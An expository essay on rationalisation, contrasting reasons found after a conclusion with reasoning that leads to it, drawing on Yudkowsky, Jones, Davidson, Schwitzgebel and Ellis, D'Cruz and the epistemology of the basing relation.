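# Rationalisation and rational decision: reasons found after the conclusion and reasons that lead to it

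## Deciding from reasons and finding reasons afterwards

Rationalisation is the search for good-looking reasons for something a person has already concluded, done or come to want. People who rationalise are usually sincere and believe that these reasons are the real basis for their conclusion. Psychologists study how often this happens and whether people can notice themselves doing it. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask what goes wrong when the conclusion comes before the reasons, since much respectable thinking also happens in that order.

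### The two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on reasoning, contrasts two people who face the same problem. One of two sealed boxes up for auction holds a diamond, and nobody knows which. The boxes carry inconclusive signs of what is inside. For example, a certain coloured stamp appears more often on boxes with diamonds, while a shiny surface may suggest there is no diamond. The first person, a curious inquirer, writes down every sign on both boxes, weighs them against each other, and only then writes a conclusion at the bottom of the page. The second person argues for a fee. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for this person's services, so the arguer starts by writing at the bottom of the page that the diamond is in box B. The arguer then fills in the lines above with signs that favour B, such as the stamp on B and the shine on A, and leaves out any that favour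 A.

The two pages could look much the same, with several identical lines and the same final sentence. They differ in how they were written, which Yudkowsky describes as a direction of flow. The inquirer starts without knowing the conclusion and reasons forward to it from the evidence, while the arguer starts with the conclusion and reasons backward to find evidence to present for it.

Three questions about a page of reasons for a conclusion are easy to confuse: what caused the writer to reach the conclusion, how well the reasons support it, and whether the writer would have concluded something else if the evidence had been different.

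The arguer wrote "B" because of the fee, not because of anything about the boxes. If the other owner had bid more, the arguer would have written an equally fluent page in favour of A. The inquirer's conclusion was based on the signs.

Support is a relation between the reasons and the conclusion, and the history of the page does not alter it. The stamp on box B is really there, and such stamps really do turn up more often on boxes with diamonds. A reader who waves the page away because of the fee throws out the stamp along with it. The trouble is in what the arguer left off, because a reader who takes the list for a complete one will overrate box B. (A reader who knows how the arguer picked the signs can correct for this, and probability theory supplies the method.)

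Suppose the stamp had been on box A instead. The inquirer would write a different page and might reach a different conclusion. The arguer would keep the same conclusion, leave out the stamp and look for other evidence to support it.

A conclusion caused by evidence is usually sensitive to evidence too, since different evidence would generally have led to a different conclusion. But a belief that evidence caused can stop responding to evidence. Testimony may convince a juror on Monday that a defendant is guilty, and by Thursday the juror may be so attached to that conclusion that no further testimony could change it. Conversely, biased reasoners can keep some sensitivity to evidence. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2016), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Ellis follow the psychologist Ziva Kunda in allowing that even strongly motivated people may give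 up a favourite conclusion when they can find no minimally plausible justification for it.

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, remarked that whether someone is rationalising has nothing to do with how good the reasons are. A person who gives a perfectly sound justification is still rationalising if the wrong aims and sensitivities lie behind it.

Strictly speaking, the hired arguer does not rationalise. Schwitzgebel and Ellis require rationalisation to be at least weakly sincere and exclude deliberate lies, whereas the arguer knows about the fee and need not believe anything on the page. The story still bears on rationalisation because one person can be the owner who wants a certain answer, the arguer who supplies the reasons, and the reader who finds them convincing.

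Yudkowsky argues that reasoning forward from evidence to a conclusion is rationality, while reasoning backward from a conclusion to evidence merely fixes beliefs in place. Arguing for a settled proposition can persuade more people of it without making it any truer. He makes the same criticism of a scientist who takes up a pet hypothesis and then looks for an experiment to prove it. He grants that this kind of partisanship does drive science, because a prosecutor and a defender with opposite biases are easier to find than one unbiased person. But he thinks scientists would do better to design experiments that could shift their own beliefs in a direction they cannot foresee.

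Some readers of the post thought this too severe, and their objection is a good one. One of them, Adirian, pointed out that people often don't know how they reached a conclusion, and gave the example of Einstein arriving at relativity and afterwards trying to understand how he had got there. Working backwards then recovers the considerations that went into the conclusion, so that the person can check them. Another reader added that this exercise can adjust the conclusion to fit the facts. If that is right, a person who starts from the bottom line may still revise it.

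### Reasons, justifications and intuitions

A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* covers only reasons for action, but its main distinction also applies to reasons for belief. One can ask whether there is a reason for a government to tax sugary drinks, and also what the government's reason was. If the tax will help to reduce child obesity, and ministers introduced it for that reason, one consideration answers both questions. But suppose ministers introduced it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The argument from obesity is just as good, but it is not why the tax exists. Ministers who keep citing the obesity figures are hypocrites if they know this, and are rationalising if they have convinced themselves that the figures motivated them.

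Othello, an example from the same encyclopedia entry, is the reverse case. He kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. She has not, and nothing justifies the killing, but the reason he would give is the reason he acted on. He is catastrophically wrong, but he is not rationalising, unless jealousy had settled the matter before Iago produced any evidence, which readers of the play can dispute.

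A justification is a set of reasons sufficient to make an act right or a belief reasonable. A single reason may fall well short of that. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, but if it will embarrass someone in the room, that is a reason to keep quiet. Whether telling it is justified depends on which reason weighs more. People also use "offering a justification" more loosely, to mean putting forward reasons, whether or not they are sufficient. The arguer's page is a justification only in that loose sense.

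Many conclusions are intuitions, judgements that come without conscious steps of reasoning. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, quoted by the philosopher Lacewing, defines a moral intuition as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, along with a feeling of good or bad, like or dislike, and without any awareness of having searched for evidence or weighed it. Such a judgement is not necessarily poor. An experienced nurse may feel that a patient is getting worse an hour before the instruments show it. When a reader described intuitive guesses as products of non-rational processes, Yudkowsky replied that such a guess is unscientific but not irrational.

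Post hoc justification, from the Latin for "after this", is giving reasons for a conclusion one has already reached, as when someone has an intuition and then looks for reasons to support it. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed that people usually construct their moral reasoning after they have judged. Whether or not that is true, the category is wide and much of it is innocent. It includes a mathematician who guesses a theorem and then looks for a proof.

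Explaining a known fact also means reasoning backwards, and it is legitimate for a slightly different reason. A reader of Yudkowsky's post described a school laboratory thermometer that showed water boiling at half a degree below 100, and challenged the others to explain why without rationalising. They suggested that the school was above sea level, that the thermometer was badly marked, or that the water was impure. These explanations all worked back from a settled observation, but another reader pointed out that they were attempts to find the hypothesis that best fitted the data, whereas a rationaliser starts with a hypothesis and looks for data to support it.

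Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by the conclusion that the reasoner wants. It can happen before the reasoner reaches a conclusion. Someone who hopes that the diamond is in box B may examine the stamp on box A three times with a magnifying glass and glance once at the stamp on box B before making up their mind. Rationalisation is, roughly, the overlap between motivated reasoning and finding reasons afterwards. The person sincerely searches for reasons for a conclusion they already favour, but the search is steered by something that isn't evidence for it.

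### Where the word comes from

The critical sense of "rationalisation" comes from early twentieth-century psychoanalysis. In 1908 Ernest Jones, a British physician, read a paper on "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" to the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg. In *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), Sigmund Freud credited the paper with giving psychoanalysis "a valuable concept and an indispensable term".

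Jones (1913) reprinted the paper in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, a collection whose contents he had freely revised. It starts from Freud's finding that a number of mental processes have causes that the person does not suspect. Jones extended this to the large majority of mental processes in a normal person. He observed that people asked about those causes respond in one of two ways. Some find the question silly. A man out for a stroll, asked why he turned down a particular street, says that he decided to; asked why he wears a stiff collar, he may humour the questioner with "to keep warm". Others have a false explanation ready. Jones thought that everyone needs a connected and logical account of his own conduct and opinions. When an act threatens to look irrational, the person supplies "a false explanation that has a plausible ring of rationality". Jones first reserved "rationalisations" for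 explanations meant for other people and called the private ones "evasions", then conceded that no sharp line divides them and that one word might do for both.

One of his examples is a man who grows up among Baptists. The man thinks it unworthy to hold a belief merely because his friends hold it, so he undertakes what seems to him a dispassionate examination of the evidence and finds it overwhelming. He is offended if anyone says that he is a Baptist because his father was. The same arguments, put just as eloquently, fail to persuade a man from a Catholic family. Another example comes from medicine. For centuries doctors gave hysterical patients asafoetida and valerian, on the theory that the womb had wandered and that foul smells would drive it back into place. Doctors kept prescribing the drugs after they had abandoned the theory. Teachers of neurology, who had to give their students some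 explanation, said that the drugs were "antispasmodics", and doctors gave the active ingredient of valerian in a sugar coating to hide the unpleasant taste, although the treatment had originally been chosen for its unpleasantness.

The valerian case is the stronger of the two because the historical record shows that the treatment came before the modern reason for it. For the Baptist, Jones had only the contrast with the Catholic. That contrast shows that something besides the arguments influenced at least one of the men, most likely both, but it doesn't show which of them has gone wrong, or that the Baptist would have ignored better arguments on the other side. Jones offered illustrations but no measurements.

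Jones also made the charge of rationalisation very hard to escape. He held that when a person thinks the origin of a belief too obvious to look into, and resists looking, we are right to suspect a concealed and unwelcome cause. By that rule, denying the charge counts as evidence for it. In the preface to the same book, he wrote that critics who called Freud's conclusions illogical were reacting defensively against what they did not wish to recognise. Perhaps some were. But even if all of them were, this would explain only why they objected, and somebody would still have had to answer their objections to Freud's reasoning.

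Yudkowsky dislikes the word "rationalisation" because, he argues, nobody can make rational what was not rational already. He compares using it to calling lying "truthization". A reader took a milder view, suggesting that "reason" means both logic and motive and that "rationalisation" may simply have come from "rationale".

That double meaning helps to explain why philosophers of action use the same word in almost the opposite sense. The usage goes back to a 1963 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). For Davidson, to rationalise an action is to explain it by the agent's own reason, with no criticism intended. Suppose someone flips a switch, wanting to light the room and believing that the switch will do it. The want and belief together rationalise the flipping, and Davidson argues that they also cause it. The light also alerts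 a prowler outside, but the want and belief do not rationalise that, since the person did not know the prowler was there. Such an explanation justifies the act only in what Davidson calls a "somewhat anaemic" sense, meaning that there was something to be said for the act from the agent's point of view.

Davidson knew that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. This distinction also interested Jones, but the two men used "rationalisation" for opposite cases. Suppose the ministers taxed sugary drinks for the sake of their shares, and not because of the obesity argument. In Davidson's usage the argument then fails to rationalise the tax, while in Jones's usage it is a rationalisation because the ministers did not act on it.

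Psychologists have mostly kept Jones's sense of "rationalisation". *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2022) describes a person who acts, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often ends up adopting them. The invented reason consists of a belief and a desire, as a real reason does on Davidson's account, which may be why people so easily mistake it for a real one. From here on, "rationalisation" always has the critical sense.

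The definitions leave two large questions open. The first is when reasoning after the fact is a fault. The order of events can't settle this, or the mathematician with an unproved theorem would be as much at fault as the minister with the shares. Cushman's title also suggests that there may be something to be said for even the faulty cases. The second question is what a rational way of deciding would be. The curious inquirer seems the obvious model, but saying that the inquirer "works out how they weigh against each other" leaves most of the difficulty unexplained. The inquirer has to know which signs to look for, how much each is worth, and when to stop looking. It is also far from clear that a person with one afternoon and a dozen other things to decide should decide that way at all.

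## What counts as rationalisation

A mathematician may guess a theorem before looking for a proof, and a minister may decide to defend a tax that benefits his shares before looking for arguments. Both find their reasons after reaching their conclusions, so timing alone cannot define rationalisation. Schwitzgebel and Ellis define it by what guides the search for reasons. Their main example is a customer called Dana.

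Dana buys a newspaper, and the seller gives her a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once and feels lucky. Then she thinks of reasons to keep it. She tells herself that anyone who can't give correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that a couple of last week's papers were wet, so she has been overpaying and this makes up for it, and that almost everyone keeps wrong change when it is in their favour. If she had seen another customer do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

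### The conditions

Dana favours a conclusion before she has any grounds for it, because of an influence that is not evidence for it. That influence then biases her search for reasons. She sincerely accepts the reasons she finds, and the influence is not among them. If any of these conditions is missing, the case is not rationalisation.

Dana favours the conclusion that she may keep the money. Schwitzgebel and Ellis always take the thing rationalised to be a belief or something close to one, such as a judgement or an expressed opinion. To rationalise an action is to rationalise a belief about it, for instance that it was permissible or at least not foolish. Suppose Dana had bought the paper for a neighbour, didn't care who ended up with the $20, and decided that the neighbour could keep it because everyone does. Her reasoning would be poor, but it would not be rationalisation, because she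 favoured no conclusion. Some cases are unclear, because a person need only lean towards the conclusion, not yet believe it. Someone who hopes the diamond is in box B and is still inspecting the stamps may or may not have begun to lean.

Dana leans towards keeping the $20 because she wants it. Her desire is a distorting factor, because it has no bearing on whether she may keep the money. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine someone reading a study by the Ice Cream Manufacturers' Advocacy Group claiming that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. The reader expects the study to be bad, looks for a flaw, and concludes from fairly light evidence that the researchers probably put healthier people in the ice-cream group. Like Dana, this reader favours a conclusion in advance and searches for reasons to support it. But the reader has good grounds for suspicion, because the sponsor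 profits from the result and the result is hard to believe. The reader is therefore biased but not rationalising. If the owner of a sorbet company raised the same doubts in the same words, only because ice cream is the competition, those doubts would be a rationalisation.

A reader may have good grounds for suspicion, but one who kept insisting on this flaw after learning that the researchers had assigned people at random would be more suspicious than those grounds justify. By the same condition, people who are rightly confident of an intuition and look for the argument later are not rationalising. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of someone who is sure that it is wrong to kill an unwilling person for organs that would save five others.

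A wish can also start an inquiry without spoiling it. In a 2007 post, Schwitzgebel describes someone who wonders whether it would be all right to ask a co-worker out, mainly because they want the answer to be yes. They correctly conclude that it is all right, but they would have concluded otherwise if it hadn't been. Dana's desire both raises the question and lowers the standard that her reasons have to meet. *Rationalization as performative pretense* (D'Cruz, 2014) cites psychological research on how this happens: people ask whether they can believe a welcome claim but whether they must believe an unwelcome one, and it takes much less evidence to answer yes to the first question.

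Schwitzgebel's post also describes the reverse case, a person so enchanted by the idea of communist revolution that they will endorse a particular revolutionary act almost regardless of how poor the reasons are, even though they sincerely want to reject it if it is wrong. Schwitzgebel first thought this was a better example of rationalising than the date, but conceded that it wasn't a great case after a reader replied that it was just bad reasoning. His later definition with Ellis requires both a desire to show that the conclusion is reasonable and a distorting factor that biases the search.

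If Dana told a friend that the seller had insisted she keep the change, knowing that he hadn't, she would be lying. The definition requires weak sincerity, which means accepting, at least for a time, that the reasons support the belief well enough to make it rational. *A Theory of Rationalization* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) was an earlier attempt at the definition, and a reader raised the case of a cynical rationaliser who will say whatever gets other people to agree. Schwitzgebel excluded this person, but thought that sour grapes often fall in between, since people who say that what they missed wasn't worth having may only half accept it.

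The remaining condition is that the person doesn't mention the distorting factor. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, retells a story about Daria, a friend of the philosopher Adam Elga, who believes in astrology. Elga showed her reputable studies finding that the position of distant stars at a person's birth has no effect on personality or prospects. Daria admitted that the evidence was strong and that she had none against it, but she believed as firmly as before because astrology made her happy. Her belief is less justified than Dana's, but she is not rationalising. She says openly why she keeps believing, so a critic can challenge that reason. Dana doesn't mention her desire for the $20, so a critic could refute everything she says about the seller, the wet papers and other customers without addressing it.

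Dana has money to gain and a conscience to quiet, but people can rationalise without either. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's other main case is Mitchell, a graduate student whose philosophy seminar is reading Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Mitchell detests Kant's opaque style and the authoritarian tone he thinks he detects. He doesn't fully understand the book, and the first commentary he finds condemns most of its central arguments. He immediately adopts the commentary as his reason for rejecting them. He would happily swap it for other harsh criticisms, but he doesn't consider more charitable readings. Even if the commentary is entirely correct, Mitchell is rationalising, because he accepted it out of dislike for Kant's prose.

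The authors explicitly assume that disliking Kant is not good grounds for thinking that his arguments fail. Someone could dispute this, because obscure prose sometimes hides a gap in an argument, and a reader who has often found such gaps might have some reason to expect another. Calling Mitchell a rationaliser therefore requires a view about what is evidence for what, so two people could agree on every fact about his psychology and still disagree about whether he is rationalising.

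### Two tests, and why they can mislead

Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for rationalisation. Test A is whether the person would have stayed about as confident if the reasons had not been available, either finding other reasons or giving up on justifying the belief. Test B is whether, without the preference, the person would have thought the same reasons too weak to justify that much confidence. A yes on either test points towards rationalisation.

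For Dana, the answer to both tests is yes. If last week's papers had been dry, she would have found some other complaint, and if the money had gone to another customer, she would not have accepted her own arguments. *A Theory of Rationalization* includes a case that illustrates Test A over a lifetime. Philip, a nineteenth-century slave-owner, goes to university and becomes a professor of philosophy. He keeps meeting arguments against slave-ownership and always has a defence. His defences change as his education proceeds, but he remains committed to the same conclusion.

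The tests are described as diagnostic because a person can rationalise and get a no, or get a yes without rationalising. If no excuse had occurred to Dana, she might have given up her conclusion and called the seller back. That would be a no on Test A, even though in the case as told she did find excuses and did rationalise. A habitual rationaliser will also sometimes find excellent reasons. Mitchell might happen on a criticism of Kant so strong that a fair-minded reader would have accepted it too. He would then get a no on Test B, even though his dislike had biased his search.

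The ice-cream reader shows that a yes can mislead as well. Without that flaw, the reader would have stayed about as sure that the study was poor and would have looked for another flaw. Without the prior suspicion, the reader would not have accepted such weak evidence of a flaw. So the reader gets a yes on both tests without rationalising, because the suspicion was warranted. Test A also gives a yes for people who have more good reasons than they mention. Someone who cites one study to show that smoking causes cancer would be just as sure without it.

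The tests concern what would happen to a belief if things were different, whereas the definition concerns how the person actually searched for reasons. Nobody has a full record of that search. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that it will often be hard to say how far other people, or we ourselves, have rationalised.

### Rival accounts

Philosophers have usually defined rationalisation by a mismatch between the reasons a person offers and what really explains the belief or action. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite Audi's *Rationalization and rationality* (1985) as an example of this approach, which they accept as a broad description that needs refining. D'Cruz reports that Audi analyses the rationalisation of a past action as a "purported account" of it.

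*A Theory of Rationalization* gives a mismatch account. A person rationalises a belief when they explicitly try to justify it, so that it will look rational to themselves or others, and come to accept one or more of these justifications as its rational grounds, but the belief's causes are "very different" from those grounds. Schwitzgebel chose the loose phrase "very different" because the reasons a rationaliser finds usually help cause the belief, or at least sustain it afterwards. He also wanted to exclude people who get their grounds slightly wrong, such as someone who remembers hearing a piece of news from Isaura when it was her husband Jeffrey who told them.

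A reader objected with the case of another mathematician. She believes a claim in a difficult area, looks for arguments her colleagues will accept, follows a vague hunch and finds a good one, which she takes as the rational grounds of her belief. All four clauses seem to apply to her, yet she has done nothing wrong. Schwitzgebel replied to objections of this sort that a justification becomes a new cause of the belief once the person accepts it as compelling, so the reason given is then also a cause. That seems right for the mathematician once she has finished, but it helps less while she is still offering an argument she only half trusts for a claim she believes on other grounds. Her case is easier under the definition Schwitzgebel gave with Ellis. If nothing irrelevant to the claim's truth made her favour it, there is no distorting factor, even if her reasons differ from the causes of her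 belief.

D'Cruz disagrees about what goes on in the rationaliser's mind. He models it on a conversation in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father to take care of his half-sisters, and he plans to give them £3,000. His wife Fanny asks how he can rob their only child of so large a sum. She adds that the sisters are only half-blood relations and that his father was probably light-headed. John remembers that his father never named a figure. He reduces the gift to £500 for each sister, then to £100 a year for their mother. Fanny objects that people with annuities live for ever, so he settles on an occasional present of £50. By the end, John has decided that his promise requires no more than neighbourly acts.

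Some of these reasons are true. D'Cruz finds three kinds of trick in the conversation. Some reasons only look relevant, such as how cheaply the sisters will live. Others are relevant, but the couple give them too much weight, such as their son's interests. The rest are claims that nobody can easily check, such as the one about annuities.

The couple's reasoning puzzles D'Cruz because most philosophers of belief accept that people cannot consciously settle what to believe by weighing things they themselves regard as irrelevant to whether it is true. An offer of a million dollars for believing that the earth is flat gives someone a good motive to believe it, but it won't persuade them. Yet D'Cruz holds that rationalisers reach their conclusion by weighing reasons that they know do not establish it. His explanation is that they are only performing deliberation, and that they end up with an attitude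 of pretence rather than a belief. The pretence functions much like a belief, guiding what they do and letting John feel real indignation if someone accuses him of breaking his word. An honest friend could make it collapse, and the couple would then feel that they had known all along.

The doubtful step in D'Cruz's account is the claim that rationalisers know their story is false. He argues that we hold the Dashwoods in contempt, which would make no sense if they were merely deluded. But people also blame each other for careless beliefs. A driver who sincerely thought the road was clear because he hadn't looked is still at fault. The feeling of having known all along is also weak evidence, since hindsight gives the same feeling to people who knew nothing. D'Cruz himself allows that pretence can turn into belief and that a very skilled rationaliser may lose all awareness that the story is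 false. His account fits the Dashwoods but is less convincing for Jones's Baptist, who for all anyone can tell really does find the evidence overwhelming.

The philosopher Summers argues in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc* (2016) that people who rationalise sincerely explain what they did, but their explanation is much worse than another one that is available. It may even be true. For example, a guest who abruptly leaves a party says that he is going to see a friend, and he is, but a better explanation is that the friend is his drug dealer and he is an addict. The account usefully corrects the idea that a rationalisation must be false, but it is too broad as a definition. Someone who blames a headache on the weather, never having heard that caffeine withdrawal causes headaches, also sincerely gives a worse explanation than one that is available. That mistake can come from ignorance alone, without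 anything steering the person away from the truth.

Cushman applies the word more broadly, to any beliefs and desires that people construct to make sense of what they have done. In this sense, people rationalise when they notice their own furtive glances and flushed cheeks and conclude that they are falling in love. In another example, researchers tricked participants into thinking that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. The participants' preferences then shifted towards the destination they thought they had chosen.

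A flushed face is fair evidence of love, so the first example need not involve a distorting factor. Cushman's usage is also narrower in one respect, because it starts from an action and so hardly applies to Mitchell's opinion of Kant. Ellis and Schwitzgebel argue in their reply to Cushman, *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), that he has not described the paradigmatic form of rationalisation. The psychologists Kristin Laurin and William Jettinghoff, commenting on the same article, had expected a third meaning, used in their field, in which people rationalise when they see their society as better than it is. No single meaning is the correct one, but the choice affects what an experiment can show. Evidence that people invent reasons for what they did, or adjust their preferences to match it, is evidence of rationalisation in Cushman's sense. To show rationalisation in the stricter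 sense, a researcher also needs evidence that a distorting factor biased a search for reasons.

### Lies, excuses and self-deception

A guest who arrives an hour late for dinner and blames a bus breakdown that never happened is lying. If the bus did break down and made the guest late, the same words are an honest excuse, a plea that one is less to blame than it appears. A reader of Schwitzgebel's 2007 post described a case between excuse and rationalisation, in which someone is late out of lethargy and cites the slow bus. The bus really was slow, and might have made them late anyway, but they mention it to avoid answering for the part that was under their control.

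Confabulation is a sincere but invented account of why one did or chose something, and it need not serve any wish. Suppose a guest picks up the nearest bottle of wine in a shop and, when the host asks why they chose it, sincerely replies that it seemed right for the season. The guest has no favoured conclusion that depends on this explanation. A confabulated account can also be a rationalisation if, for example, self-interest shaped it.

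Wishful thinking is believing something because one wants it to be true, and it need not involve any reasons. The guest may have set out late, confident that the roads would be empty, without asking why they would be. Rationalisation does not require wanting the conclusion to be true. A jealous man who takes every delayed train as proof of an affair may be rationalising towards the conclusion he most dreads.

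Self-deception is harder to separate from rationalisation, partly because philosophers disagree about what it is. On Alfred Mele's account, as D'Cruz summarises it, self-deceived people believe something false because desire has biased their thinking, although their evidence better supports the truth. They need not know the truth or intend to deceive themselves. The usual example is a husband who believes that his wife is faithful, despite the evidence, because he cannot bear the alternative. He may never argue the point even with himself, in which case he offers no reasons that could be a rationalisation. Mitchell, by contrast, may be right about Kant and so not deceived about anything.

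The two often occur together. D'Cruz describes Fred, whose paper a prestigious journal has rejected with a painstaking list of its faults. When accused of not supporting his thesis, Fred answers that his work is too creative and unorthodox. He ignored the relevant literature, he says, because nobody can be expected to read everything. He also says the referees are conservative, or lazy, or planning to steal his ideas. Unlike the husband, Fred has a reply to the evidence. D'Cruz denies that this is biased inquiry, since Fred never tries to find out whether the journal was right. By contrast, Mele's self-deceivers still aim at the truth, however badly desire distorts their inquiry.

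### Matters of degree

Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe Miguel, who would be slightly inclined to think that a certain reason makes a belief rational if he had no preference in the matter. But a distorting factor gives him a preference, which makes him moderately confident that it does. If he is only a little more confident than he should be, they hesitate to say that the factor has guided his reasoning. They see no sharp line between Miguel and Dana.

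Small excesses of confidence can add up, though. Suppose a conclusion depends on five independent assumptions, each of which deserves a probability of 0.8. The probability that all five are true is about 0.33. A person who rates each assumption at 0.9 will put that probability at about 0.59, and so will think all five are probably true, even though each rating is only slightly too high. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that rationalisation can work through many slight biases like these as well as through one large one.

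Honest and dishonest reasoning can also alternate within a single discussion. D'Cruz imagines a married couple debating whose parents are frailer, when the unspoken question is whose parents they will visit next. One cites cataracts and the other a gouty foot. The illnesses are real, and if one parent needed bypass surgery, that would settle the matter. D'Cruz also recalls a more clearly dishonest case, in which a student who ate meat argued in class that vegetarianism was immoral because other plant-eating animals would starve if humans ate only plants. A classmate ended the argument with one question, "Is that really what you think?"

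A person's history with a question can also make it less clear whether they are rationalising. Dana had never considered whether to keep wrong change. Someone who once accepted the conclusion for different reasons is rationalising now to the extent that a distorting factor makes them favour it now and biases their present search for reasons. A later inference can also be sound in itself but depend on an old rationalisation. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine Dana, some time after the newspaper incident, seeing a man called Julio keep extra change that a café worker has given him. She reasons that it was all right for her to keep hers, that Julio's situation is no different, and so that he may keep his. She has no stake in Julio's money, and the reason she gives is the reason she believes it, but she would not have that reason if she had not wanted the $20 herself.

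## Having a good reason and believing for that reason

Mitchell rejects Kant's arguments because he dislikes the prose, but he may have picked up a commentary that is right on every point. He would then have a good reason for his belief without holding the belief for that reason. Epistemologists have studied this distinction for decades, mostly without rationalisation in mind, and the most direct argument that rationalising spoils a belief depends on it.

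### A juror with good evidence

Marta sits on the jury in a murder trial. The defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim and left fingerprints on the weapon, and several eyewitnesses saw him at the scene. Marta understands all this evidence. But she disliked him on the first morning because of his smirk, and decided then that he was guilty. She is still sure because of that dislike. When another juror asks why she thinks he did it, she sincerely cites the fingerprints and the eyewitnesses.

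Marta has propositional justification for believing that the defendant is guilty, which means that she has sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not she does. An equally attentive juror who can't make up his mind has it too. Doxastic justification belongs only to beliefs that people hold. Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* gives the usual definition, on which the person must have sufficient reasons, believe the claim, and hold the belief in a way that is appropriately connected to those reasons. In an example from Demircioğlu's *The Holism of Doxastic Justification* (2025), Holmes and Watson have the same evidence against a butler, but Watson suspects him because of his "suspiciously trimmed moustache". Both have propositional justification, but only Holmes has doxastic justification.

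Most epistemologists use the term "basing" for the connection that Watson lacks. A belief is based on a reason when the person holds it for that reason. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes four kinds of account of basing, which appeal to what causes the belief, what the person takes to be a good reason, what would make the person give the belief up, and what the person would say in its defence.

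### What makes a reason the basis of a belief

On the causal account, a belief rests on a reason that produced it or keeps it in place. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a reason that keeps a belief in place to a rope holding up a hanging plant. Some philosophers count reasons that produced a belief but no longer keep it in place, because most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia and still seem justified in believing it. As most people would expect, the account implies that Marta's belief rests on her dislike, since the evidence neither produced it nor keeps it in place.

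The main argument for this account, as presented in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause* (Schönherr, 2022), is that the reasons for which people believe something help explain why they believe it, and that a reason can explain a belief only if it is one of its causes. The philosopher John Turri compares this to a baseball game in which Curt Schilling pitched the Red Sox to victory while Pedro Martinez, who would also have won it, sat in the clubhouse. Nobody would mention Martinez in explaining the win. On this argument, the fingerprints likewise don't explain Marta's belief, because they didn't cause it.

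But a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause the belief about his leg, but is not part of his reason for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Suppose that hearing about the fingerprints made Marta feel sick, that feeling sick made her hate the defendant, and that the hatred convinced her he was guilty. The fingerprints would have caused her belief, but they would not be her reason for believing it.

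Causal theorists have tried to exclude such chains. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which has the awkward result that someone who infers a second claim from a first, and a third from the second, does not base the third on the first. Ru Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes the reason supports it. Turri requires that the way the reason causes the belief display one of the person's cognitive habits, such as a way of drawing inferences, so dropping tea and feeling sick don't qualify.

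Neta's *Basing is Conjuring* raises the same difficulty with a less exotic case. So-Hyun recognises a hairless dog as a Chinese Crested because she remembers what the breed looks like. She noticed the dog only because her friend Adede pointed at it and named the breed. So-Hyun doesn't trust Adede about dogs, although her evidence shows that she should. Adede's remark is therefore a good reason that So-Hyun has, and it helps explain why she believes the dog is a Chinese Crested, but it is not a reason for which she believes it.

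On the doxastic account, a belief rests on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for the belief. Marta thinks the fingerprints are good evidence of guilt, so her belief would rest on them. This makes the account a poor test for rationalisation, because people who rationalise sincerely accept the reasons they offer. The account also fails in a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Ezekiel's cult leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, as he accepts whatever the leader says, but that does not make his belief that it is raining rest on his belief in God. Robert Audi and Helen Longino avoid both problems by requiring a suitable cause as well as the belief that the reason is good.

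The doxastic account is partly right, though. Neta imagines an eminent statistician telling So-Hyun that her evidence, all of which is true, does not support her conclusion about the dog. She has lost none of her evidence and learned nothing against the conclusion, but her belief is now less justified. This is easy to understand if believing something for a reason involves taking the reason to support it. But it is hard to say what "taking" amounts to. In *What the Tortoise Should Do*, Miracchi Titus and Carter describe a dilemma. If basing is a neutral process, it leaves out the person's own grasp of the reason. If it requires a further principle linking reason to belief, it demands too much thought and threatens a regress, since people would presumably need a reason for applying that principle too.

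On Ian Evans's dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief on losing the reason. A belief that vanishes when a surgeon removes a tumour doesn't count as revised. If the laboratory withdrew the fingerprint report and the eyewitnesses admitted that they had seen someone else, Marta would still think the defendant guilty, so her belief doesn't rest on this evidence.

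The account has to allow for someone who has ten reasons, each sufficient on its own, and who would keep the belief after losing one of them. Evans replies that this person still has the disposition to revise, but the other nine reasons mask it. Marta's defender could then say that her dislike masks a disposition to follow the evidence. The fact that she would stay convinced doesn't rule this out by itself. One would also have to know what she would do if the dislike were gone.

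The remaining accounts are based on how people defend their beliefs. Leite (2004) observes in *On Justifying and Being Justified* that people who are asked what they base a belief on usually think about the subject matter, not their own psychology. If someone answered that, to the best of their knowledge, their reasons were such and such, we would often tell them to make up their mind. Leite argues that sincerely declaring one's reasons ordinarily settles what they are, much as sincerely declaring an intention ordinarily settles what one intends. The declaration also obliges the person to find better reasons or give up the belief if the declared reasons prove inadequate.

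Marta has declared that her reasons are the fingerprints and the eyewitnesses, but Leite makes exceptions for irrationality. He holds that basing a belief on reasons involves a commitment to drop or moderate the belief if the reasons fail. If Marta shrugged when the laboratory withdrew its report, that would suggest that she had never made this commitment. But people also break commitments they have made, so her shrug might not be enough to show that she hadn't made it.

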